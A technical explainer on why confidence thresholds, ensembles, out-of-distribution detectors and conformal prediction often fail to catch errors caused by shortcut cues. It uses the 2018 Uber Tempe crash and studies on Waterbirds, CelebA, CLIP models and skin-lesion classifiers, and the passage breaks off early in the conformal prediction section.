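On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

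The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor management of safety risks and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The risks Uber failed to manage included the software's limitations.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The table shows how its classification and prediction changed.

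| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
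| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software used context to predict where objects would go. It gave pedestrians near a crosswalk an expected destination, but it did not predict from location alone that pedestrians elsewhere would cross the road. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It also predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

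The missing crosswalk was therefore only part of the problem. According to the NTSB report's description of the software, the crosswalk rule affected predictions about people the system had already classified as pedestrians, although one passage in the report also attributes the failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. In this case, the software mostly applied its assumptions about vehicles and bicycles. It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever the classification changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road.

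Uber had designed these assumptions into the software, so they were not learned shortcuts. The effect was similar, because an expectation that usually holds led to a wrong prediction when someone did not follow it. But a designed assumption is easier to correct once people notice it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

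A learned shortcut might also have contributed to the wrong classifications, but the sequence of labels alone doesn't show why they were wrong, and it doesn't include confidence scores. Still, the repeated changes in label were a sign of uncertainty, and the software could have slowed the car in response. Instead, it treated an unidentified object as stationary and planned to drive past it.

### Why can't a moving car abstain at no cost?

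When a medical classifier abstains, a doctor can usually review the image later. A driving system cannot abstain in the same way, because if it does nothing, the car continues at its current speed.

A car that waits for better evidence has less distance left in which to stop. Uber had designed its software to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company was worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. After the delay, the software was set to slow the car only gradually, because it did not brake hard unless doing so could avoid the collision entirely.

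Earlier braking might have saved the woman. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the system's sensors worked perfectly. The system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

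Braking whenever the software is unsure also causes problems. Suppose a system makes ten decisions per second and abstains on one in a thousand. That is 36 abstentions an hour, and few passengers would tolerate that if each came at a separate moment and made the car brake. Sudden braking can also cause rear-end crashes. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving test cars driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

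The software can also hand control to a person, but that person needs time to react. Uber's system could predict when a car was about to leave the mapped area, so it gave an early warning. In Tempe, it could not anticipate the emergency, and its alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The risk of abstaining also depends on speed. After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that it had removed the one-second delay without causing more false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. That result doesn't show that the same policy would work on faster roads, where hard braking is more dangerous and cars need more room to stop.

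Chow's rule can account for the harm each error does if the probabilities are sound. Suppose failing to brake for a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. The car should then brake unless it is at least 99.9% confident that it does not need to. The imaginary model that copies the brake light is 99.8% confident whenever the light is off, so this rule would make it brake almost all the time. If unnecessary braking were bad enough to lower the threshold to 99%, the model would never start braking, even for a pedestrian in plain view.

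## Does a stricter confidence threshold remove these errors?

A stricter threshold removes some confident errors and cannot add any, because it only turns answers into abstentions. But on cases where a cue misleads the model, it can remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The model's remaining answers on those cases are then less accurate than before, even though its average accuracy across all the questions it answers has gone up.

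The main evidence comes from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which tested abstention on five datasets with known cues.

### Results on five datasets

The researchers divided each dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. They trained an ordinary network on each dataset, then raised the confidence threshold and measured selective accuracy in every group. They used the group labels only to score the results.

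| Dataset | Task | Cue | Usual worst group | Worst-group accuracy as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | is the person in the photograph blond? | gender | blond men | falls |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird? | background | waterbirds on land | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | does the X-ray show fluid around the lung? | a support device, such as a chest drain | patients with fluid and no device | mixed |
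| CivilComments | is the online comment toxic? | mention of a Christian identity | toxic comments that mention one | mixed |
| MultiNLI | does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | negation words, such as "never" | "neither" pairs with a negation word | rises slowly |

The cue rarely points to the wrong label in the training data. For example, only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photographs show blond men. For the X-rays, the researchers strengthened the cue by choosing training images so that device and disease matched in 90% of them.

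As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in CelebA's worst group fell steadily. The more confident the model was about a picture in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. Anyone who checked only the average would have missed this and concluded that abstention was working.

On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The rises were small, except at very low coverage, where few answers remain and the estimates are noisy. The lack of consistent improvement matters most for the X-rays in CheXpert-device, where the worst group includes untreated patients.

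The best result was on MultiNLI. When the model answered only half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Abstention therefore cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three-quarters in the next-worst, and the accuracy gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

These results are based on ordinary softmax confidence. Jones and colleagues repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with a random part switched off each time. An answer counts as more confident if its probability varies less between runs. With ten runs per case, the pattern was similar, but worst-group accuracy dropped slightly more on Waterbirds and improved slightly less on the X-rays.

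### How can accuracy fall as the threshold rises?

The explanation depends on how confidence is distributed among a group's right and wrong answers. For a model with two labels, Jones and colleagues convert the probability p of the predicted label into a confidence of ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 1 at 0.88 and about 2 at 0.98. To put right and wrong answers on one scale, they define a case's margin as this confidence if the answer is right and its negative if the answer is wrong. The blurred mallard that the bird classifier called a landbird at 0.55 has a margin of −0.1, and the woodpecker it called a waterbird at 0.97 has a margin of −1.7.

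A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(x) is the share of cases with a margin of x or less, the selective accuracy is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

The numerator is the share of cases that the model answers correctly, and F(−τ) is the share that it answers wrongly.

Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups. The large group has 95% of the cases and an average margin of 1.5. The small group, where the cue misleads, has the other 5% and an average margin of −0.5. The last two columns count the small group's answers per 10,000 cases across both groups.

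| Threshold (as a probability) | Coverage | Average accuracy | Large group | Small group | Small group, right | Small group, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 90.2% | 93.3% | 30.9% | 154 | 346 |
| 0.73 | 85.4% | 94.5% | 97.4% | 24.1% | 79 | 250 |
| 0.88 | 68.2% | 96.9% | 99.1% | 17.8% | 33 | 154 |
| 0.95 | 48.5% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.5% | 11 | 79 |

Average accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, but accuracy in the small group falls from 31% to 13%. The small group's share of errors grows from about a third to more than five-sixths, so a larger proportion of the remaining errors comes from the misleading cue.

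The strictest threshold still removes 267 of the small group's 346 errors, which helps if a person handles those cases well. But it also removes 143 of the group's 154 right answers, leaving 11 right and 79 wrong. Abstaining at random on the same number of cases in this group would do better, leaving about 28 right and 63 wrong.

Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for groups whose margins are symmetric around their average and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of F is concave below the average. A stricter threshold steadily improves such a group's accuracy if that accuracy is at least 50% without a threshold, and steadily reduces it otherwise.

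Raising the threshold slightly removes some of the remaining right answers and some of the remaining wrong ones, and accuracy improves only if it removes a larger fraction of the wrong ones. In a bell curve, a cut further out in the tail removes a larger fraction of what remains. If the average margin is negative, right answers are further out than wrong answers of equal confidence, so the higher threshold removes a larger fraction of the right answers and accuracy falls. This holds for any left-log-concave distribution, including normal and uniform distributions and an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread.

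The theorem fits the CelebA results, where worst-group accuracy started below 50% and fell as the threshold rose. It also helps explain why earlier studies found abstention useful, since they mostly measured average accuracy, which usually starts well above 50%.

### Groups that start above 50%

Real margins are often skewed. Jones and colleagues extend the theorem only to some skewed distributions, in which the skew reinforces the existing trend. A group that would improve with symmetric margins still improves if its margins are skewed towards confident right answers, and a group that would get worse still does if its margins are skewed towards confident errors.

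The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device fall outside both cases. Their accuracy starts above 50%, but their margins have a longer tail of confident errors. As the threshold increases, their accuracy first rises and then falls. Jones and colleagues do not determine exactly which distributions produce this pattern.

A stricter threshold can lower accuracy on the answers that remain. Suppose a model labels pictures of 100 birds and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A threshold of 0.7 removes 20 errors made on blurred pictures and 10 right answers, so accuracy rises to 71%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 removes 40 more right answers but only 5 more errors, because the other 15 are confident errors caused by the background. Accuracy falls to 40%. A developer who tested only the 0.7 threshold might wrongly expect a stricter one to be safer for this group.

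### Does abstention at least help every group equally?

Even when the worst group improves, other groups may improve much more, as on MultiNLI. To measure this disparity, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a "group-agnostic reference". At every threshold, the reference keeps as many right answers and as many errors as the model, but selects them at random, regardless of group. The two therefore have the same average accuracy, and any difference in a group's accuracy comes from how the model's abstentions are distributed across groups.

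In the bell-curve example, the 0.88 threshold keeps 73% of all right answers and 22% of all errors. The reference would apply those percentages to each group. In the small group, it would keep about 113 right answers and 75 errors, for an accuracy of 60%, compared with 18% under the real threshold.

The researchers also calculated a best case, the "Robin Hood reference", which keeps right answers from the worst group first and errors from the best group first. In the example, it could bring both groups to about 97%. Nobody could use either reference in practice, because both require knowing the right answers and the groups in advance. On all five datasets, the real models fell well short of even the group-agnostic reference in the worst group, though one might hope that a good confidence score would land between the two references.

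Jones and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid. A threshold first removes the cases closest to a coin toss, those with a margin near zero. For a worst group that starts above 50% to keep up with the reference, it needs enough of its cases there:

(density of the other groups at zero margin) / (density of the worst group at zero margin) ≤ (error rate of the other groups) / (error rate of the worst group).

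Suppose the worst group has a 40% error rate and the others have 5%. Cases with confidence near 50% would then have to be at least eight times as common in the worst group as in the others, so the model would have to be unsure more often where it makes more errors. A shortcut tends to prevent this because the cue raises the model's confidence.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the two groups' margin distributions are log-concave and differ only in that one is shifted towards error, the worst group does no better than the reference at any threshold, and usually does worse. The X-ray data roughly fit this pattern. In simulations where the margins followed bell curves with different averages and spreads, the worst group did worse than the reference under most settings, but sometimes did better, particularly when its margins were tightly clustered.

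### Newer models, same images

The researchers in that study knew about the cue in the networks' training data. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested OpenAI CLIP, LAION CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on large collections of captioned images and not on Waterbirds. These models classify a picture by comparing it with short texts, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and choosing the closest match.

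Sahoo and colleagues labelled the Waterbirds test pictures in two ways. In the first, the texts named 200 species, and the researchers combined the species scores into one score for waterbirds and one for landbirds. In the second, the texts used only "waterbird" and "landbird". The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores, which they call the margin, although it does not depend on whether the answer is right. With two labels, this gap ranks pictures exactly as softmax confidence does. The table gives selective accuracy at three thresholds, set so that the model answers about 90%, 80% and 70% of pictures.

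| Model | Texts | Worst group, 90% | Worst group, 80% | Worst group, 70% | Average, 90% | Average, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | species | 69.4% | 71.9% | 76.0% | 87.4% | 93.1% |
| LAION CLIP | species | 70.0% | 74.3% | 78.6% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| SigLIP | species | 93.3% | 94.7% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP | two labels | 42.8% | 41.1% | 39.2% | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| LAION CLIP | two labels | 27.0% | 23.3% | 21.4% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
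| SigLIP | two labels | 48.8% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 85.4% | 89.7% |

Average accuracy rises in every row. Worst-group accuracy rises in the three rows where it starts above 50% and falls in the three where it starts below, as the theorem would predict for symmetric margins. SigLIP's fall of 1.5 points could be noise, but LAION CLIP falls by 5.6 points. Each model processed each picture only once, so the choice of texts alone determined whether a stricter threshold helped or harmed the worst group.

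Even when a stricter threshold helps the worst group, it may not help that group as much as the others. With species names, OpenAI CLIP made errors on 28.1% of the worst-group pictures it answered at the middle threshold, compared with 22.7% for the group-agnostic reference. Across both sets of texts, the worst group did clearly worse than the reference in five of the six tests.

The researchers also checked whether the background affected confidence by pasting the same birds, at the same size and position, onto different backgrounds. With species names, moving a bird between land and water changed the gap between the scores 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as moving it to another background of the same type. This ratio is a rough measure of the cue's effect, because any new background changed the scores somewhat and pasted pictures can look unnatural. But accuracy also changed as expected in every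 comparison, rising when birds moved from the wrong type of background to their usual one and falling when they moved the other way.

These models date from 2021 to 2023, and stronger ones may start with higher worst-group accuracy, but they won't necessarily abstain more evenly across groups. The larger version of OpenAI CLIP was right on 95.0% of the pictures with species names, compared with 84.5% for the smaller version. But at the middle threshold, the larger version's coverage of the group it answered least often was 31.8 points below average, while the smaller version's gap was 13.3 points. For LAION CLIP, the larger version had the smaller gap.

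### Would a better confidence score help?

A different confidence score might rank the cases better. Sahoo and colleagues tried the highest raw score alone, instead of its lead over the runner-up. On Waterbirds with species names, this made abstention much more even across groups. At the middle threshold, coverage of the least-answered group was 4 to 6 points below average, instead of 13 to 22. With the two-label texts, worst-group accuracy no longer fell as the threshold rose. So a group that starts below 50% accuracy doesn't necessarily get worse under every score, because each score produces its own distribution of margins.

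With species names, the change raised the average error rate among answered pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass and dim light, using the highest raw score increased the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points instead of reducing it. A developer therefore could not safely assume that the score would work on one dataset because it worked on the other.

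Rabanser and Papernot provide a more general account of what separates a real model from one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. They prove that the gap in selective accuracy, at any given coverage, is at most the sum of several terms:

- Noise. Some cases are ambiguous even for the best possible model.
- Approximation error. The model has not learned the best possible rule.
- Ranking error. The model accepts cases on which it is less likely to be right ahead of cases on which it is more likely to be right.
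- Statistical error. A finite test set gives an imprecise result. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases.
- Practical slack. Training may stop short of the best solution, or the model may face different data in use.

A shortcut can contribute to several of these terms. The sharp picture of a woodpecker is not ambiguous, so calling it a waterbird with 0.97 confidence combines approximation error with ranking error. In the two-feature X-ray example, the ideal model's confident errors are noise, because the lung and the marker both indicate the wrong label. If the hospital changes and the marker becomes less reliable, the additional errors come from the change in data. A better confidence score could fix the ranking error but could not add information missing from the X-ray.

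Their experiments support the emphasis on ranking. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, rescaling the scores of three types of network left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks can reorder the cases, and it narrowed the gap most. The gap widened when the researchers corrupted test photographs more severely, and when they tested a cancer detector on tissue images from another hospital.

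Those experiments measured averages and did not use datasets with a known shortcut. A small average gap can hide a high error rate in a small group. In the bell-curve example, average accuracy at the 0.88 threshold is only 3 points below the ideal, but more than 80% of answers in the small group are wrong.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe checking for ranking error by training a second model to predict where the first will be wrong. If the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking has room to improve. To predict errors caused by a shortcut, the second model would need enough bias-conflicting cases to learn from, and a typical dataset may have very few.

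### Making the groups equal before abstaining

Jones and colleagues also tried changing the model. If abstention magnifies existing differences between groups, a threshold should affect the groups more evenly when the model's accuracy is similar in all of them.

They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the training method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Waterbirds on land are only about 1% of the training pictures, so a model can do badly on them without raising that average much. Group DRO instead calculates the average loss in each group and minimises the largest of these averages. If waterbirds on land have the highest loss, training concentrates on them until another group has a higher loss.

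The resulting models had much smaller differences in accuracy between groups. Worst-group accuracy now improved on all five datasets as the threshold rose, at a rate close to that of the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls remaining on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The worst group's margins also became much more like the average, although the method does not directly aim for this. This similarity matters because a single threshold treats two groups alike at every setting only if their margins have the same distribution.

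The other groups included a few exceptions. In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy dropped when the model answered only about 20% of all cases, but the estimates were unreliable because it was then answering fewer than 1% of the cases in those groups. The researchers also read the 20 examples from these two groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 were mislabeled. In two CivilComments groups, accuracy rose only slowly, but the curves looked normal once the researchers removed comments that human raters had disagreed about. Some apparent confident errors may therefore be labeling mistakes.

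On some datasets, the comparison does not isolate the effect of group DRO. A large network can memorise the rare examples, as happened in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and the training loss then no longer shows which group the network handles worst. Group DRO often needs a strong penalty on large weights to limit this memorisation. On Waterbirds, Jones and colleagues set the penalty 10,000 times higher for group DRO than for ordinary training, and the learning rate 100 times lower, so some of the improvement could come from those settings. But on CivilComments, the two methods used the same penalty, learning rate and batch size, and group DRO still helped.

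The main obstacle is that group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Someone has to suspect the cue and then record it, for example by noting whether each X-ray shows a drain. The finished model doesn't need these labels for new patients. Other methods train without group labels, but the group DRO experiments don't show how a threshold would affect models trained that way.

### When does a stricter threshold help?

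A stricter threshold helps most when the model is already fairly accurate in every group and most of its errors have low confidence. For example, SigLIP with species names had a worst-group error rate on Waterbirds that fell from 6.7% to 3.5% as coverage fell from about 90% to 70%. On NICO++, the same reduction in coverage cut the error rate in the worst setting by more than 60% for all three models. In both cases, the models already classified most examples in every group correctly.

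The Waterbirds and X-ray results show that accuracy above 50% is not enough. Developers have to measure selective accuracy in the group where the cue misleads, at the threshold they intend to use. They should also count the errors that remain and the cases they would send to a person. A threshold might be worthwhile even if it lowers the group's selective accuracy, provided that people can review the extra cases and judge them accurately.

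That measurement needs a fair number of labelled cases from the group, because a strict threshold leaves few answers to count. If a model answers 25 cases and gets 20 right, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 91%. Sahoo and colleagues set 25 answered images as the minimum for reporting a group's error rate, and their smallest group had 134.

Labels are often missing when a model is used in a new hospital or with a new camera. Some methods estimate the model's accuracy there from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they fail on datasets with a strong spurious correlation between groups and labels. When the researchers tested five of the methods separately on each category of object, which removed that correlation, the estimates ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and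 0.79. The methods are therefore least reliable when an operator needs to know whether a shortcut is causing errors.

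## Do ensembles, out-of-distribution detectors or conformal prediction catch them?

All three methods catch some shortcut errors, but none does so reliably. An ensemble helps only if its members have learned different cues. An out-of-distribution detector flags unfamiliar inputs, but a bias-conflicting case may contain nothing unfamiliar. Conformal prediction guarantees how often its prediction sets include the right label on average, but the rate can be far lower for a small group of cases.

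### When do the members of an ensemble disagree?

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. It averages their probabilities. Suppose two networks classify the woodpecker over the lake. If one gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.97 and the other gives it 0.03, the average is 0.50, and the ensemble will abstain under any reasonable threshold. If both give it 0.97, the average is also 0.97, and the ensemble is as confident in the wrong answer as each network is.

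*Shifts* (2021), which presents a dataset for testing models under changed conditions, argues that ensembles may help because each member may pick up different spurious correlations, and averaging then reduces their effect. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, however, ensembles relied on the simplest feature just as single networks did.

Researchers often split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average entropy of its members and the disagreement between them. They calculate the disagreement, called mutual information, by subtracting that average from the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It is high when each member gives a high probability to its own answer and the answers conflict. For the two networks that disagree about the woodpecker, the averaged probabilities have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, and each member has an entropy of 0.19 bits, so disagreement accounts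 for 0.81 bits.

*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) used this measure to study shortcuts. Ensembles of three small networks sorted handwritten digits into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. The researchers coloured either the whole image or one pixel in the corner red, green or blue to match the image's class. The cue appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images.

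When 95% or more of the training images were fully coloured, the ensemble members disagreed almost completely on most test images, although each predicted its answer with near-total confidence. The one-pixel cue had a similar but weaker effect. When that pixel was in every training image, the members disagreed at first but agreed later in training.

The test images, however, were black-and-white zeros, which lacked the cue and belonged to none of the three classes. A network that has learned "red means 1 to 3" has no rule for a white digit, so its choice probably depends on chance details of its training, which differ between networks. Wimmer and colleagues also tested black-and-white digits from the familiar classes. Ensemble members generally disagreed less on these, though members of ensembles trained with colour in every image still disagreed strongly on the least certain cases. Those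 ensembles classified only 41% of the familiar digits correctly, compared with 97% for ensembles trained without a cue.

Neither test included a misleading cue. If one of these ensembles is given a red 8 and all three members have learned the colour rule, all three will probably answer "1 to 3" with high confidence, and the ensemble will not abstain. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that members can all learn the same shortcut and show no conflict. Their results suggest that an ensemble may detect when a cue is missing, but do not show that it would detect when the cue points to the wrong answer.

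An ensemble of ordinary networks also does little to improve abstention when the cue usually predicts the label. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) tested several methods on Waterbirds pictures in which background and bird type were as strongly correlated as in the training set. At 90% coverage, the ensemble's selective accuracy was 98.9%, compared with 99.1% for ordinary softmax confidence. Few of those pictures were bias-conflicting, so the comparison is weak evidence about errors caused by the background.

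### Can training make the members use different cues?

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a way to force the members apart. They train the first network as usual. The second has to fit the same training examples, but it also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled images. With two labels, the penalty for each unlabelled image is

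−ln(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the first network's probabilities for the two labels, and q₁ and q₂ are the second's. The sum in brackets is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each drew a label at random from its own probabilities. If the first network gives a label 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second also gives it 0.9, and 0.20 when the second gives it 0.1.

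If the first network relies on colour and the unlabelled images combine colours and shapes in new ways, the second network can fit the training data and still disagree with the first on the new images by relying on shape. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two equally predictive features. Their proof requires the unlabelled data to contain the combinations missing from the training set.

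The method worked well on artificial shortcuts. In one experiment, each digit had its own colour in the training images and a random colour in the test images. An ordinary network got 12.3% right, and the better of the two networks trained to disagree got 90.2%. The gain was smaller on Waterbirds, from 86.0% to 88.7%. On tissue images from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from that hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different one.

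These figures are for the better network of each pair. Both networks fit the training data, so to pick the better one, a developer needs some labelled cases in which the cue doesn't match the label.

Abstention doesn't require that choice, because the system can withhold an answer whenever the members conflict. In the earlier X-ray example, suppose one network uses only the marker and the other uses only the lung. They agree on exactly the X-rays that the ideal model answers at a threshold of 0.9, so abstaining when they conflict works as well as that threshold does. This is a large improvement on the marker-only network, but the system still answers incorrectly on X-rays where both features mislead.

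Pagliardini and colleagues measured confidence, but on unfamiliar objects. They trained ensembles of four networks on five kinds of object, then tested them on photographs from another collection. Ordinary ensembles and networks using Monte Carlo dropout often classified these with a probability above 0.9. The ensembles trained to disagree mostly stayed below 0.7, and their accuracy on familiar objects was nearly the same (91.2%, versus 92% for ordinary ensembles).

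The method can also create a new shortcut. If the second network can easily distinguish the unlabelled images from the training images, it can match the first network's predictions on the training images and give different ones on the unlabelled images, without learning another feature of the object. This might happen if the unlabelled images are X-rays from a different scanner.

The main difficulty is therefore finding suitable unlabelled data, which later work tries to generate. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) used diffusion models to generate images in which the usual cues don't occur together. The resulting ensembles were about as diverse as those from methods that require collecting extra data. A companion paper, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals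 and Diverse Ensembles*, reports that diffusion models trained only on data with correlated cues can produce such images at certain stages of training, and that ensemble disagreement on these images was enough to remove the dependence on shortcut cues.

### Can a detector recognise a lake without a bird?

An out-of-distribution detector scores how familiar each input looks and flags those below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. They then report the false-positive rate at 95% retention, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts.

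Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied how shortcuts affect out-of-distribution detectors. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Their detector used the energy score, which combines all of a network's raw scores into one number. They tested it on land and water scenes without birds, which contain the cue but no core feature, and on pictures with neither. The table gives the detector's false-positive rates.

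| Background matches bird | Land and water scenes without birds | Other scenes (iSUN) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 57.4% | 43.9% |

The detector got worse on all three kinds of picture as the correlation rose. For the birdless scenes, almost all of the decline came between correlations of 50% and 70%, but its size is uncertain because the results varied a lot between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Even when the background carried no information about the bird, the detector accepted most of these scenes, presumably because they resemble the training backgrounds whether or not the network has learned a shortcut.

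The predicted labels show more directly that the networks used the background. On average, they classified 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as "waterbird" and 80.7% of the birdless land scenes as "landbird". The same happened with hair colour in CelebA photographs. Most of the grey-haired people in the training set were men, and the networks classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

A woodpecker over a lake poses a different problem, because both are familiar and only the combination is rare. Under Ming and colleagues' definitions, the picture belongs to the training distribution, so a detector that accepts it is working correctly. A developer therefore can't use the false-positive rate on empty lakes to estimate how many misclassified woodpeckers the detector would accept.

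### Do better detectors solve the problem?

Some detectors use the network's internal features instead of its final scores. The Mahalanobis score, for example, measures how far an input lies from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much that class varies in each direction. In Ming and colleagues' tests with the 70% correlation, the false-positive rate on pictures without the cue was 47.5% for softmax confidence and 0.8% for the Mahalanobis score. On the birdless scenes, the Mahalanobis score only reduced the rate from 74.7% to 69.4%.

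Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed a detector, SPROD, specifically for inputs that share a spurious cue with the training data. It works in three steps:

- It averages the features of each class's training examples to get a prototype, and classifies every training example by its nearest prototype.
- It splits each class into the examples it classified correctly and those it mistook for another class, and gives each subgroup its own prototype. Landbirds that it mistook for waterbirds probably have water behind them.
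- It reassigns each example to the nearest prototype within its class and recalculates the averages.

SPROD then scores a new input by its distance to the nearest prototype. The table compares the false-positive rates of softmax confidence, a detector that measures the distance to nearby training examples, and SPROD. All the unfamiliar inputs in these tests share spurious features with the training data.

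| Dataset | Softmax | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| UrbanCars (city or country car) | 97.3% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo (24 kinds of animal) | 83.8% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet (100 kinds of object) | 74.1% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Average | 88.4% | 58.4% | 49.1% |

On average, SPROD did 9.3 points better than the best of the eleven methods it was compared with. Half of that gain came from UrbanCars. SPROD barely improved on nearest neighbours for Waterbirds, and it still accepted nearly all the bald men in CelebA.

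The nearest-neighbour result on Waterbirds is far better than any result Ming and colleagues got on scenes without birds. One likely reason is that Zohrabi and colleagues took features from a general pretrained network, whereas Ming and colleagues used a network trained on the biased bird pictures. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained their network further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for methods that use internal features. A separate network that never learned the shortcut may therefore be a better detector than the classifier itself.

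Still, SPROD would probably not flag the woodpecker over the lake. Its extra prototypes make rare combinations count as familiar, so the picture would lie close to the prototype for landbirds on water. That prototype might also lead SPROD to label the bird correctly, which would be better than abstaining, but the false-positive rates do not show whether SPROD labels such birds correctly.

A detector that recognises unfamiliar inputs can still be poor at detecting wrong answers. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained skin-lesion classifiers only on photographs without rulers, then tested them on 250 photographs with rulers, so the rulers were unfamiliar objects and not a learned shortcut. Neither softmax confidence (AUROC 0.49) nor an ensemble (0.50) distinguished the photographs with rulers from those without, but the Mahalanobis score did to some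 extent (0.77). However, it was slightly worse than softmax at distinguishing wrong diagnoses from right ones (0.62 against 0.64), and much worse in a similar test with annotations on breast ultrasound images (0.53 against 0.66).

Anthony and Kamnitsas also removed each ruler digitally and checked whether the diagnosis changed. Some diagnoses were right only when the ruler was there, and these made up a larger share of the ruler photographs that passed the softmax threshold than of those before filtering. Selective accuracy can therefore overstate how well a model will do once the cue stops helping. They recommend filtering first by distance and then by confidence. The remaining answers were more accurate and fewer of them depended on the ruler, but the model abstained more often. The distance filter would probably have flagged fewer ruler photographs if rulers had been common in the training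 data.

### What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single answer. A developer chooses a target, such as 90%, and the method builds sets that include the right label at least that often on average. In a two-label task, a set with one label counts as an answer and a set with both counts as an abstention.

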